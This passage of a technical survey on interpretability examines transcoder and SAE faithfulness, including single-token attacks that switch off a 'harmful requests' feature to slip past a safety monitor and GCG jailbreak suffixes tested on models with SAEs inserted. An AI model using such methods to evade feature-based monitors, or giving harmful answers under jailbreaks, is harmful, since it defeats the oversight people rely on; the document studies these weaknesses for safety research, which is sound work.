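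Jacobian matching adds this penalty to the transcoder's loss:

‖J_MLP − J_T‖²

The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries in the two tables. In the example, six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6.

Computing the full tables would be extremely expensive. For a residual stream vector of 4,096 numbers, each Jacobian has about 16.8 million entries, and it changes with every token and layer. Olah therefore estimates the penalty with random vectors v, using the fact that, up to a constant, it equals the average of

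‖J_MLP v − J_T v‖²

The product of a Jacobian and a vector is the slope in one direction, which standard software can compute without constructing the table. In the example, each of the three entries of v is +1 or −1 at random. Of the eight possible vectors, the two whose entries all have the same sign give 12 and the other six give 4, so the average is (2 × 12 + 6 × 4)/8 = 6, the same as the exact penalty. Training can use one or a few random vectors at a time and let the errors average out. *Assessing local deformation and computing scalar curvature with nonlinear conformal regularization* (2025) uses the same method, known as Hutchinson's estimator, to control the Jacobian of a different kind of network.

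In the toy network, the penalty removed the datapoint feature, so the transcoder no longer treated p as a special case. The features for the first three positions remained slightly distorted.

Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe Jacobian matching as forcing a transcoder to follow a procedure more similar to the original model's. Olah makes a weaker claim and discusses two complications.

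One problem is that a transcoder can match the slopes artificially. Take a feature with the activation ReLU(100x − 99.99) and a decoder weight of 0.01. At x = 1 its activation is only 0.01, so an ordinary sparsity penalty, which adds up activations, is tiny for this feature. But the feature adds 1 to the slope because its encoder weight is so large. With enough features like this, a transcoder could have the right Jacobian at its training points without having the right mechanism. In research on adversarial attacks against image classifiers, a related problem is called gradient masking. Olah found that a tanh penalty helps significantly, since it levels off as activations grow and so comes closer to counting active features. He also suggests penalising each feature's contribution to the Jacobian, which for this feature is 100 × 0.01 = 1.

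A perfect match between the Jacobians may also be undesirable. Suppose one active concept is spread over ten neurons that also help represent other things (superposition). Olah expects the original model's Jacobian to have one strong direction, from that concept, and nine weak ones, from the neurons' other uses. A readable transcoder should reproduce the strong direction and leave out the weak ones, so its Jacobian should differ somewhat from the original's. This is a rough expectation about real models that Olah did not measure.

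Transcoders for real models are far from matching the original MLP's Jacobian. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the Jacobians of an MLP in Gemma 3 4B and its per-layer transcoder. Nearly all of the agreement came from features that closely copy a single neuron of the MLP. The other features alone reached only about 0.05. If Olah is right about superposition, even a faithful transcoder would score below 1, but nobody has worked out how far below. Features that score 0.05 still seem unlikely to describe much of how the MLP responds to small changes in its input.

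Even a transcoder that matches the original model's outputs and Jacobians perfectly on the training data can differ from it on adversarial inputs. In a ReLU network, the output and Jacobian at an input determine the function only up to the nearest point where a unit switches on or off. Beyond that point, two networks that agree at the input can give different outputs. Jacobian matching therefore constrains a transcoder only in a small region around each training input, and a jailbreak may be far outside these regions.

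### A circuit with a missing step

Cross-layer transcoders can fail in a way that per-layer transcoders cannot, by leaving out an intermediate step. Researchers demonstrated this in a one-week project connected with the autumn 2025 round of SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research. They set the weights of a small network by hand so that it computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

Each of the four inputs is +1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first MLP layer has four neurons:

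e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second MLP layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. If a is −1 and b is 1, then e is 0 and f is 1. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. If both XORs are true, the sum e + f + g + h is 2 and i is 1. Otherwise the sum is less than 2 and i is 0.

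The researchers trained a PLT and a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features at each layer. Both reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly. In the PLT, the second-layer features read only e, f, g and h, and fired only when the whole expression was true, as the real neuron does. But with enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT had no active features at the second layer, and its first-layer features wrote the final answer directly.

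The CLT's eight features worked as a lookup table. Four each fired on one of the four input combinations that make the expression true. The other four fired when one of the XORs was false, and cancelled the corresponding outputs.

An attribution graph from this CLT would show the inputs determining e, f, g and h, and separately determining i, but not that i depends on e, f, g and h. When the researchers cut the connection between the two layers of the real network, it failed to compute the expression. Someone relying on the graph would have expected the cut to make no difference.

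A feature that writes to several layers isn't always a mistake, because successive layers sometimes only reinforce the same concept. The researchers propose to test for this by cutting the connection between the layers for that feature. The behaviour should survive the cut if the layers only reinforce each other, but break if the later layer transforms an intermediate result, as it does here.

The example also weakens the case that matching the model at every layer keeps a transcoder faithful. Olah argues that this requirement limits how far the mechanisms can diverge, because the transcoder has only one nonlinear step per layer. The Boolean CLT met the requirement, with the right values of e, f, g and h after the first layer and the right value of i after the second. But it computed i from the original inputs instead of from e, f, g and h. A PLT's second layer can do this only if it reads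 those inputs from the residual stream and does not use the intermediate results.

### Why the loss favours skipping steps

A CLT has a lower loss if it uses a shortcut that is equally accurate and has fewer active features. In the Boolean network, first-layer features had to be active anyway to reproduce the first layer. Letting them write to the second layer as well added almost nothing to the loss, whereas any active second-layer feature would have added to the sparsity penalty.

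The form of the penalty makes the difference in cost very large. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a description of a software library for training CLTs, gives a penalty that, for each feature, has the form

λ × tanh(c × ‖d‖ × z)

where z is the feature's activation, c is a constant, and d is a single long vector made by joining together the feature's decoder vectors for all the layers it writes to. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, d has a length of √4 = 2. Four separate features, each writing to one layer, would have a combined length of 4.

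The tanh function reduces the penalty for extra decoders even further, because it levels off at 1. With an activation of 1 and c = 4, a feature that writes to one layer has a penalty of λ tanh(4), or about 0.9993λ. If it writes to four layers, the penalty is λ tanh(8), or about 1.0000λ. The three extra decoders together add less than 0.001λ, but one extra active feature adds almost λ.

Another way to train CLTs is to fix the number of active features in advance. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base that kept the 360 highest-scoring features for each token across all 36 layers. This method needed no penalty to limit the number of features, so a feature could write to more layers without being penalized. Writing to more layers even made a feature more likely to be kept, because its score was its activation multiplied by the length of its joined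 decoder vector.

If the incentive affects real models, early layers should have more active features than they need. The SPAR project found this in GPT-2 small. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers, while PLTs trained in the same way had similar numbers at every layer. Zhuo and colleagues found a weaker form of the pattern. Layer 3 had 13.8 active features per token, although the first few layers were among the easiest to reproduce, and the last layer had only 0.9. They link the early surplus to the small penalty for extra decoders. However, the number of active features peaked at 14.4 in layer 16, one of the hardest layers to reproduce, so the CLT had not moved most of the computation to the start of the model.

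These counts are indirect evidence, because an uneven distribution of features does not show that any particular step is missing. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports a preliminary result from two public CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature relied on writing to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron in the original MLP, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. The paper takes this as a sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful, but a feature that correctly represented a concept built up over several layers would not resemble a single neuron either. The SPAR researchers also compared circuits from CLTs and PLTs in a real language model and got conflicting explanations of the same behaviour, but they couldn't tell which was right without a known mechanism.

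The SPAR researchers think the most promising remedy is to add up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors separately, so that writing to four layers would count as 4 instead of 2. They had not tested it, but someone who had tried it on CLTs for Qwen 3 replied that it made little difference to how features were distributed across layers. The tanh function may explain this, because a penalty already close to its maximum barely changes when the length inside the function doubles. The researchers also suggest letting each feature write only to the next few layers, which would prevent the longest shortcuts but not the short ones.

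### An input that reveals the missing step

The CLT in the Boolean experiment agreed with the original network on every input the network was designed for. The function below illustrates how a one-step version could fail on other inputs. Its weights are not those of the CLT the researchers trained.

i′ = the sum of ReLU((s(a − b) + t(c − d))/2 − 1) over s = ±1 and t = ±1

The sum has four terms, one for each combination of inputs that makes the expression true. If a and c are 1 and b and d are −1, the term with s = t = 1 is (2 + 2)/2 − 1 = 1, and the other three are 0. If only one XOR is true, no term is above 0. The one-step function therefore gives the same output as the two-step network on all 16 inputs.

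Now let the inputs take values other than +1 and −1.

| a, b, c, d | Two-step original | One-step version |
|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75, −0.75, 0.75, −0.75 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2, −2, 2, −2 | 5 | 3 |
| 2, −2, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |

With inputs of 0.75 and −0.75, the differences a − b and c − d are both 1.5. In the original network, e and g are each 0.5, and their sum equals the threshold of 1, so the output is 0. The one-step version averages the two differences and subtracts 1, which gives 0.5. With inputs of 2 and −2, both differences are 4. In the original, e and g are each 3 and the output is 3 + 3 − 1 = 5, while the one-step version gives (4 + 4)/2 − 1 = 3. If the output measured something dangerous, an analyst who studied the one-step version would underestimate it on this input.

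The last row is also outside the training data, but the two versions agree on it, as they do whenever c equals d, whatever a and b are. A tester who changed only a and b would therefore find no differences, however many unfamiliar inputs they tried.

Jacobian matching would rule out this one-step version. Near the input in the first row, a small increase in a raises the original's output by the same amount, but raises the one-step output by only half as much. However, a different one-step function passes that test too:

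i″ = the sum of ReLU(s(a − b) + t(c − d) − 3) over s = ±1 and t = ±1

This function matches both the outputs and the slopes of the original on all 16 inputs (taking the slope of ReLU at 0 to be 0, as standard software does). It also gives the correct values of 0 and 5 in the third and fourth rows. But matching slopes at the training points has only moved the disagreement to other inputs. If a is 1.5, b is −1.5, and c and d are 0, the original gives 1 and this function gives 0.

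### Whether a different route matters if the answers agree

A commenter on the SPAR researchers' results asked them to show inputs on which the CLT and the original model give very different outputs, and suggested trying values other than +1 and −1. In the commenter's view, an unfaithful circuit, such as one with a missing step, matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about behaviour outside the training distribution.

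One of the researchers agreed that the test was worth doing, but did not accept that faithfulness means agreement on unfamiliar inputs. Two models might both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. They would always give the same answers, but an explanation of the first would be false of the second. The researcher added that a CLT is meant to show how the original model solved a task, which perfect reconstruction does not guarantee. The commenter did not want to argue about the definition of faithfulness, but still cared only about wrong predictions.

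The commenter's standard is right for the tracking premise, which is only about outputs. But the row in the table where c equals d shows how hard that standard is to apply by testing. Even if the outputs agree on many unfamiliar inputs, the tester may have missed the inputs where they differ.

The researcher's broader definition also matters for anyone who wants to change a model and not just predict it. Suppose a safety team wants to disable the Boolean network's answer by removing e, f, g and h. In the original, i would then always be 0, but i′ in the one-step version would be unaffected because it doesn't depend on them, even if the two versions agreed on every possible input. If "behaviour outside the training distribution" included behaviour after such edits, the two positions would be much closer, since most differences in mechanism would then lead to some wrong prediction.

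### How far the toys apply to large models

The toy experiments show that good reconstruction can coexist with the wrong mechanism. They give little evidence of how common this is in a language model, partly because some shortcuts need unusually few features in toy networks. The Boolean CLT needed only four features to recognise every combination that makes the expression true. If the network had to check 20 XORs instead of two, there would be over a million such combinations, while the two-step circuit would need only 41 neurons. The SPAR researchers acknowledge that lookup tables may be impractical in larger models, and that a CLT might then have to learn the intermediate steps.

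Even if a complete lookup table is impractical, a transcoder could store a partial one, with shortcuts for combinations that are common in its training text. It could do badly on the rest with little effect on its average loss. R and M would then differ most on rare combinations, and jailbreaks are often rare combinations of familiar elements. Neither toy experiment tested whether transcoders learn such partial tables.

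The crafted inputs in the table are also easier to produce than a real attack. In the toy, anyone can set a to 0.75 directly. An attacker on a language model chooses tokens, and the vectors that reach an MLP depend on how the earlier layers process them. R and M may differ on many vectors that no prompt can produce. Both toys also consist only of MLP layers, so they cannot show how a transcoder's mistakes would change which tokens the model attends to.

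## Inputs crafted to switch sparse features on or off

An attacker who can only choose tokens still has a lot of control over sparse features. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) reports that changing a single token replaced most of the features that SAEs found in short texts. The paper did not test transcoders.

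### Changing one token

Li and colleagues used SAEs with about 16,000 to 131,000 features each for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. The texts were mostly 5 to 30 tokens long and came from four collections: harmful and harmless requests, business and sports headlines, positive and negative film reviews, and sentences about the arts and the sciences. Each trial used a pair of unrelated texts, such as a request for help with insider trading and a question about how analogue watches work. For every combination of model, SAE and collection, the researchers chose 200 pairs with few features in common.

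They added "The previous sentence is about" after each text and recorded the SAE's features at the last word, where the model should be preparing to name the topic. They measured the overlap between two texts as the share of their strongest features that the texts had in common, so if 28 of the top 100 are the same, the overlap is 28 per cent.

The attacker could replace one token or add one at the end. A search program estimated which tokens would change the features as desired, tested a batch of them and kept the best. The attacker sought to change either the whole list of features or just one. In a targeted search, the goal was to make the text's features resemble those of the unrelated text, and in an untargeted one, only to change them. The table gives four of the researchers' examples, with ranks counted from the feature with the highest value.

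| Original headline | Changed headline | Effect on the features |
|---|---|---|
| Federated sales decline in August | Federated defenses decline in August | Overlap with a sports headline rose from 27.1% to 61.3% |
| Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views | Office UITableView Sees Profit Below Views | Overlap with the original fell from 100% to 23.8% |
| Google shares bounce up 18 in trading debut | Google shares estate up 18 in trading debut | A feature from a baseball headline rose from rank 9,715 to rank 9 |
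| Colgate to cut workforce | Colgate mycelium cut workforce | A strong feature fell from rank 4 to rank 1,247 |

Targeted attacks on the whole list nearly doubled the overlap with the unrelated text. Untargeted attacks reduced the overlap with the original to about 20 to 30 per cent. Attacks on a single feature succeeded for over 60 per cent of the features chosen, and for about 90 per cent when the aim was to switch the feature off. That last figure matters most for a safety monitor that raises an alarm when a "harmful requests" feature fires, because an attacker would want to keep that feature off. The percentages are averages over every position in the text, so an attacker who could pick the best position would do better.

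The search consistently failed to activate the features with the lowest values on a text. Li and colleagues think that many of these features are dead, meaning that no input activates them. In the targeted trials, by contrast, every feature they tried to switch on was already active on the other text, so some input could activate it. The failed attacks only weakly support a worst-case claim, because a longer attack might activate a feature that changing one token did not.

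The attacks also worked at other depths in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. In deeper layers, imitating a particular text was harder, but disrupting the original features was easier. Texts crafted against one model also disturbed another model's features, though less strongly, so an attacker may not need access to the target model.

### Ordinary synonyms

For comparison, Li and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini for 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. On average, these versions shared 66.2 to 73.4 per cent of their strongest features with the original, depending on the model and SAE. No substitution switched any of the individually chosen features on or off.

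So roughly three in ten of the strongest features change even without an attack. This may be partly because a list of active features needs a cut-off. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) examines this in SAEs that keep a fixed number of features for each token, as the Llama SAEs do. In one example, a feature ranked 128th on a sentence about someone's favourite colour fell to 205th on a paraphrase and dropped out of the active set. Features near the cut-off easily enter or leave the active set, whereas the strongest ones changed under attack but not with the synonyms.

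If a text shares only about 70 per cent of its features with a close paraphrase, as in the synonym result, then the targeted attacks' 61 per cent overlap with a sports headline is nearly as high as a paraphrase of that headline would reach.

But synonyms are a limited control. The figures for synonyms are averages over 50 versions, while the figure for each attack comes from the best token found. Synonyms also preserve the meaning of a text, whereas putting the programming term "UITableView" in a headline about office supplies does not. Random words would have made a better comparison. If a random word also cut the overlap to 40 per cent, say, much of the effect would come from putting any unrelated word into a short text, and only the rest from the search.

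### Whether the model itself changed

Li and colleagues conclude that their attacks changed the SAE's features without notably affecting the model's own activations. Their main evidence comes from linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a single property from a model's activations. They trained one probe for each model and collection, to detect, for example, whether a request was harmful or whether a headline was about business. Each probe was at least 90 per cent accurate on the original texts. On 600 attacked texts per probe, the share of cases that the probe missed rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points. They also read the models' own summaries of the texts, which rarely reflected the inserted token.

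The probes show that one broad property survived the attacks. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation vector, so it measures the vector along one direction. The vectors in Llama 3 8B have 4,096 numbers, so they can change in 4,095 independent directions without affecting the probe. One attack replaced "commit" with "Ethereum" in a request for a tutorial on how to commit insider trading. The request is still about a crime, and a probe for harmful requests should still detect that it is harmful. But the model may now also represent cryptocurrency, in which case an SAE feature for cryptocurrency would be correct to activate.

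The activations must have changed to some extent, because the SAE computes its features only from them. It is unclear whether the change was small and the SAE exaggerated it, or whether it was large and the probes missed it. Comparing how far the whole vector moved with how far it moves under synonyms and random words would be much more informative than a probe for one property.

The researchers also assume that small edits to a text change its meaning only slightly, which is often false when the edit changes a whole word. For example, "Federated defenses decline in August" no longer reads as a business headline, and "defenses" is a common word in American sports reports, so the extra overlap with a sports headline could be partly correct.

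Their attacks on features from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE features, are harder to explain this way. One feature in Gemma 2 9B fires on words such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell". In a sentence about a stabbed man who hurled a radio against a post, changing "several" to "Mesozoic" a few words earlier switched the feature off at "hurled", although the word and its role in the sentence had not changed. Yet in the original sentence the feature had also fired on "radio" and "post", so its description doesn't fully capture what it responds to. Without knowing what a feature stands for, we can't be sure it should have stayed on.

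### Two explanations for a false activation

A crafted token could switch on a feature whose concept is absent from the text for two reasons. One is encoder error, where the SAE activates the feature even though M does not process the text as if the concept were present. The other is interference inside M, where the token disturbs M's representation so that later layers respond as if the concept were present. In that case, the SAE's output accurately reflects M.

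Interference arises from superposition, because features that share too few dimensions have overlapping directions. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, express its effect as follows. Let vⱼ be the direction of feature j, with length 1, and let h be an activation vector made up of features with strengths aᵢ. Measuring h along vⱼ gives

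vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other features i. The first term is the feature's true strength and the sum is the interference.

Suppose 100 other features each overlap with vⱼ by 0.05, and feature j counts as active when the measurement exceeds 0.5. On ordinary text, perhaps four of the 100 are active with a strength of 1. The interference is 4 × 0.05 = 0.2, so feature j correctly stays inactive. An attacker who raises all 100 by 0.2 produces an interference of 100 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 1, so feature j activates even though its concept is absent.

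An SAE's encoder and the neurons in M's next MLP both measure activations this way, but with different weights. Suppose a neuron for the same concept overlaps by 0.05 with 50 of the 100 features and by −0.05 with the other 50. The contributions cancel, so the neuron stays inactive and the SAE's activation is an encoder error. If the neuron's overlaps are instead the same as the encoder's, the neuron fires too, and M makes the same mistake as the SAE.

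These explanations have opposite consequences for a replacement model's faithfulness. If a transcoder's encoder is wrong, the transcoder writes a vector that the real MLP does not write, and R departs from M. If the MLP responds to the same interference, R and M make the same error, so the tracking premise still holds, although such an attack would be bad for safety.

### Superposition as a cause of vulnerability

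Interference can mislead small networks. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that it is a major cause of adversarial examples, and possibly the main one. They trained toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then recover them. Such a network packs more features into the same space when each feature occurs more rarely in the data, so Gorton and Lewis varied how often the features occurred. They then changed each input by a tenth of the average input length in a damaging direction and measured the resulting error. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the network arranged its features in opposite pairs. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) had reported that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed.

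The relationship also held in the other direction. When Gorton and Lewis trained networks adversarially, with half of the training loss coming from attacked inputs, the networks represented fewer features per dimension. Networks without this training had about twice as much interference on average.

Making features rarer also changes the data, so Stevinson and colleagues varied the width of the network instead. Their toy networks had to identify which of several classes had the most evidence in the input. When a network had one dimension for every class, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. In narrower networks, the attacks closely matched the direction predicted from the overlaps, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97.

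The evidence from larger networks is more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues trained ten-class image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output. When that layer had two dimensions, the overlaps between classes predicted the side effects of an attack well (correlation 0.89). With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, though some attacks still succeeded. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but may not be necessary.

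Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on ResNet18, an image classifier, and on adversarially trained versions of it. At the same sparsity, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately, which the researchers interpret as a sign of less superposition. Attacks also activated more SAE features. In the last group of layers, a strong attack increased the average number from 126 to 351. This fits the idea that attacks work through many interfering features at once, but encoder errors on unfamiliar activations could produce the same increase.

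In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found that a network can become more robust without reducing superposition, a clear exception to the simple account. They estimated how many features a layer effectively uses from how evenly its total activation is divided among SAE features. Ten equally active features count as ten, but if one of them dominates, the count is close to one. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 made ResNet-18 more robust while reducing the count by up to half in early layers and raising it as much as fourfold in deep ones. Across their experiments, adversarial training tended to lower the count when the task was hard for the size of the network and raise it when the network had capacity to spare. This might reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, whose classifier was trained on ImageNet, a much harder dataset than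 CIFAR-10.

### An adversarially trained language model

Most of this evidence comes from images and toy networks. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, September 2026) extended the comparison to a language model. Elimadi trained one copy of GPT-2 small normally on a billion tokens, and a second, robust copy on the same tokens with small, damaging changes to the vectors that represent them. An attack of this kind raised the normal copy's loss by 1.642 and the robust copy's by 0.362. Elimadi then trained SAEs on the residual stream of each copy, with 12,288 features and an average of 32 active per token. Their mean squared error was 1.1601 on the normal copy and 1.1293 on the robust one, which is 2.65 per cent lower. The difference was consistent across three training runs.

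The result is in the direction the interference explanation predicts, but it is small. Adversarial training removed 78 per cent of the attack's damage but less than 3 per cent of the SAE's error. Either most of the vulnerability had another source, or SAE error is a poor measure of superposition. The robust copy may also have been easier to reconstruct because it tracked less information. It did worse on a test of completing a span of years with a later year (0.442 against 0.671).

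A toy experiment supports this last possibility. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave a network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and adversarial training made it drop exactly the 70 weak features. But the strong features were 30 times larger than the weak ones. By a rough calculation from the paper's settings, the attack was about five to seven times the largest value a weak feature could take, so keeping the weak features would have brought little benefit.

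A better SAE fit does not always mean a simpler mechanism either. In the GPT-2 comparison, Elimadi also counted how many connections between attention heads and MLPs each model needed for a grammatical task. The robust copy needed 2,000 connections to recover 95 per cent of the behaviour, and the normal one needed 16,000. But to recover 70 per cent, the robust copy needed more connections, 1,000 against 512.

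These experiments don't establish what happened in the attacks by Li and colleagues. Gorton and Lewis, Stevinson and colleagues, and Elimadi all searched for changes that increased the network's own errors, so any successful attack misled the network by definition. Li and colleagues searched for tokens that changed the SAE's features, whether or not the model responded, which can find both encoder errors and genuine interference.

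### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to check whether M acts on the concept. Suppose an SAE has a feature for French text. The experiment could go like this:

1. Craft English sentences that activate the feature, and collect real French sentences that activate it equally strongly.
2. Run M on both sets without the SAE, and measure how much probability it gives to French words as the next token.
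3. Weaken the feature's direction in M's residual stream on both sets, and measure the probability again.

If M becomes more likely to continue a crafted English sentence in French, and weakening the direction removes the effect, the explanation is interference. If the feature fires but M continues in English as usual, the explanation is encoder error. As a control, English sentences with random words inserted would show how much any odd token disturbs M. Researchers would need to repeat the test on many features, because the answer could differ between them.

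Transcoders allow a more direct test because the MLP gives the correct output for any input, so nobody has to decide what a feature means or whether the crafted text contains the concept. Suppose a crafted input x′ switches on a feature with an activation of 3 and a decoder vector dⱼ of length 1. If no other feature writes in that direction, the transcoder's output has a component of 3 along dⱼ. If the real MLP's output on x′ also has a component of about 3 along dⱼ, the activation is faithful to M. If that component is near zero, the error term MLP(x′) − T(x′) has a component of about −3 and the encoder was wrong.

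### Whether transcoders share the weakness

Li and colleagues expect transcoders to be vulnerable too, since nothing in their design or usual training protects them against crafted inputs, but the paper leaves testing this to future work. The expectation is plausible because a transcoder's encoder has the same form as an SAE's, which means many small overlaps can add up and push a feature past its threshold in the same way.

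Transcoders may have some protection, because a feature that fires when the MLP does not respond increases the training loss. But this applies only to inputs like the training text. The Jacobians of an MLP in Gemma 3 4B and its transcoder also match poorly, which is a bad sign because an attacker on R needs small changes that push the two outputs apart.

A false activation would do more damage in a CLT than in a PLT, because a CLT feature that reads at layer 3 of a 36-layer model can write to 34 layers. The error terms in a local replacement model would cancel these false contributions, but the attribution graph would still show the false feature with normal-looking connections, next to error nodes that have the opposite effect. A reader who followed only the features could mistake the false one for part of M's mechanism.

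Published attacks on transcoder or CLT features are hard to find. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026), which is among the nearest work, uses transcoders to compare attribution graphs across 30 pairs of prompts. Successful jailbreaks increased the number of forks, where one node feeds two others, by an average of 67.5 and reduced the number of chains. The extra forks could come from the original model's mechanism or from features that fired wrongly, and the graphs alone can't show which.

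The paper's transcoder measure was somewhat more stable than one that uses gradients, varying by 34 per cent of its average compared with 46 per cent. The paper presents it as 18 times more stable, but 18 is the ratio between the two measures' average values. Greater stability also doesn't show that the transcoder measure is accurate, since it could be consistently wrong.

### Training features to resist attack

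*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) proposes making sparse features more reliable by replacing random tokens with a placeholder during SAE training. If two words nearly always occur together, an SAE can learn a shortcut feature for the pair, and occasionally hiding one of the words discourages this. The method might reduce accidental errors, but random gaps are much milder than a token chosen to cause a failure. The penalty that Ladner and Althoff tried on SAEs is closer to what defending against an attack requires because it covers every point in a region, although their regions were small.

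Adversarial training of the language model itself may give it features that are easier to recover, as in Elimadi's GPT-2 experiment. A developer could do this before release, but it would not help explain an existing model, because the training produces a different model.

A replacement model's features should change under attack when the original model's representations do. Suppose a jailbreak suppresses M's internal representation of a harmful request, and M complies. If the transcoder's "harmful requests" feature stayed active, R would refuse, so the feature would be more robust than M and therefore unfaithful to it. Sparse layers can also appear robust because they discard information an attack relies on. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that jailbreaks crafted on an ordinary model transfer less well to a copy with a sparser SAE inserted.

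A faithful transcoder's features should change under attack if and only if the MLP's computation changes. One way to train for this would be to search for inputs on which T(x) and MLP(x) differ most, add them to the training data with the MLP's output as the target, and repeat. That output is always available, so nobody would have to label the attacks. But the transcoder would learn only from the attacks the search found, and an attacker could look for others.

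## Jailbreaks run with a sparse substitute inside the model

A feature that fires wrongly matters for a safety claim only if it changes the model's behaviour. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal inserted SAEs into language models and counted how many jailbreaks still worked. They were testing SAEs as a defence, so they treat a drop in successful jailbreaks as an improvement. For anyone studying a sparse copy in place of the original model, the same drop is a warning that the two respond differently to the same attack. This second reading is an inference from their data, and it applies directly only to SAEs because they did not test transcoders.

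In each experiment the SAE sat at a single layer. It encoded the residual stream vector h into features, decoded the features and passed the result on in place of h:

h → D(E(h))

The later layers received only this reconstruction, with no error term to restore what the SAE missed. The model's weights stayed the same. Unlike the replacement model R, such an SAE copy replaces only part of the original model.

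The experiments used about 218 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test collection. The main attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds a 20-token suffix to a request and improves the suffix over 500 steps. Each step uses the model's gradients to estimate which token swaps would make a harmful answer more likely. Automatic judges then decided whether the model's answer was harmful.

### Prompts on which only the original gives a harmful answer

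On Gemma 2 9B, suffixes optimised on the original model made it give harmful answers to 77.3 per cent of prompts. The same kind of suffix worked on 0.9 per cent of prompts with the SAE at layer 5 and on 51.4 per cent with it at layer 35.

The original and the copy can disagree in two ways. In a false assurance, the original gives a harmful answer and the copy does not, so someone who studied only the copy would wrongly conclude that the prompt was safe. In a false alarm, only the copy gives a harmful answer.

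Saiyed and colleagues report success rates, not the answers to each prompt, but the rates limit how common each error can be. Let a be the success rate on the original and b the success rate on the copy. A prompt that works on both adds equally to a and b, so it cancels out of the difference:

false assurance − false alarms = a − b

The share of false alarms can't be negative, so the share of false assurance is at least a − b. At layer 5 this minimum is 77.3 − 0.9 = 76.4 per cent, or about 167 of the 218 prompts, if both rates come from the same prompts. False alarms make up at most 0.9 per cent.

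| Layer of the SAE in Gemma 2 9B | Success of the original's suffixes on the copy | Minimum false assurance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9% | 76.4% |
| 10 | 3.7% | 73.6% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 63.4% |
| 30 | 8.1% | 69.2% |
| 35 | 51.4% | 25.9% |

Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, so an error at layer 5 passes through dozens of later layers and can grow more than an error at layer 35. The model's answer may also be largely determined by layer 35, which would leave the SAE less to disrupt. The SAE at layer 30 blocked more suffixes than the one at layer 20, so the trend isn't smooth.

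Two models can have similar jailbreak success rates but fail on different prompts. On Qwen2.5 7B, suffixes made for the original model worked on 58.8 per cent of prompts, and on 59.6 per cent with an SAE at layer 23. The two versions might have given harmful answers to nearly the same prompts, but these rates would also allow them to disagree on more than 80 per cent of prompts, with nearly equal numbers of false assurances (only the original answers harmfully) and false alarms (only the SAE version does).

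Sparser SAEs departed further from the original. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the success rate of the original's suffixes rose steadily with the L0:

| L0 | Success on the copy |
|---|---|
| 11 | 0.9% |
| 36 | 3.2% |
| 68 | 14.4% |
| 138 | 15.6% |
| 310 | 21.2% |

Even with 310 active features per token, far more than a person can comfortably read, at least 56.1 per cent of prompts gave false assurance. A result from one SAE is also a poor guide to the result from another, even at the same layer of the same model. At layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, an SAE from the AI company Goodfire let 22.5 per cent of the attacks through, while SAEs from another public collection let through 0.5 to 2.3 per cent.

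### Searching the copy for jailbreaks

Saiyed and colleagues also searched the sparse copy itself for jailbreaks, as an analyst who trusted the copy would probably do. The table gives GCG success rates for six models. Each cell lists the original's rate first and the copy's second.

| Model | Request without a suffix | Suffix optimised on the original | Suffix optimised on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
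| Gemma 2 2B | 13.8% / 8.3% | 53.2% / 7.1% | 9.6% / 23.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.6% / 1.8% | 77.3% / 9.2% | 31.2% / 38.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 52.8% / 33.5% | 74.8% / 38.5% | 27.1% / 41.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8% / 26.1% | 49.5% / 22.5% | 26.1% / 14.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.6% / 10.1% | 43.1% / 18.1% | 42.7% / 5.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.6% / 16.1% | 53.2% / 9.6% | 23.9% / 16.1% |

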